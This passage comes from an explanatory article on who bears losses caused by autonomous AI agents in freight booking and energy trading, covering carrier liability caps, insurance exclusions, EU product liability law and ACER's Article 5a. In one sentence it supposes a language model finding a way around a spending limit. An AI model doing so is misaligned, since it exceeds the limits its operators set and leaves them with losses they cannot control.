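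The carrier pays only for its own failures, so it owes nothing for unloading a container where the customer asked. Compensation is limited even when the carrier is at fault. Under the convention that governs international road freight in Europe, a haulier that delivers late owes at most the price of the journey. If a company paid €600 for a lorry from Rotterdam to Hamburg and lost €15,000 because it arrived ten days late, the company could claim at most €600, unless it had paid for extra cover.

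Insurance leaves a similar gap. Ordinary cargo policies cover physical loss or damage, but the standard clauses exclude losses from delay, even when an insured event caused the delay. A forwarder's liability insurance may cover its mistakes, but the forwarder should ask whether this includes bookings made by an AI agent.

That leaves the software supplier, whose contract may limit its liability to the fees it received. The EU's new product liability law, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It compensates individuals for injury, damage to private property and loss of data, so it would not help a company that paid for an unnecessary train.

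Unless a contract says otherwise, most of the loss therefore stays with the company that deployed the agent, which gives that company a good reason to set careful limits. That incentive is weaker when the forwarder chooses the software and the shipper bears the delay.

### Do self-directed systems need rules of their own?

One view is that existing duties are enough. The company chooses the agent, sets its limits and keeps the profit, so making it liable for damage gives responsibility to the party that can act on it. A rule about results also stays current when the technology changes. Article 5a applies equally to a fixed rule and a learned policy. ACER wants to keep the efficiency gains of algorithmic trading while enforcement keeps up with its speed and scale, according to *ACER highlights ‘balanced approach’ to regulate algo trading in energy markets* (Bulusu, 2026).

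The opposing view is that these duties assume someone at the company understands what the system will do. A trader can explain a fixed rule, but perhaps not a policy that changed overnight or a language model that found a way around a spending limit. Liability also deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. If a small company's agent ran up €10 million in imbalance charges but the company had only €1 million, other people would bear most of the loss.

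Regulators could address both objections without a separate body of law. They could ask for stricter testing of programs that retrain themselves, and for larger financial guarantees from companies whose agents can lose more than the company owns. Article 5a already allows for stricter testing, since it calls for controls "suitable to the business".

The case for new rules is stronger where no single company is at fault. Article 5a applies to companies that trade, so a supplier that only sells bidding software has no duties under it, even if its program sets the prices for half the batteries in a region. Each owner could test its copy, keep its records and pass every inspection, and consumers could still pay too much. A narrow rule could require suppliers to tell the regulator how much capacity their software controls. Eschenbaum's results suggest a threshold of about 30%, but they come from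 one country and less than a year of bids.

ACER receives a record of each power order, but no regulator receives a record of each freight rebooking, so nobody could say afterwards how many of the containers at a crowded port arrived there because agents had made the same choice. Collecting records of every booking would be expensive and expose commercial secrets. Regulators could instead require large forwarders to keep logs showing whether a person or a program chose each route, and ask for them only after a serious disruption.
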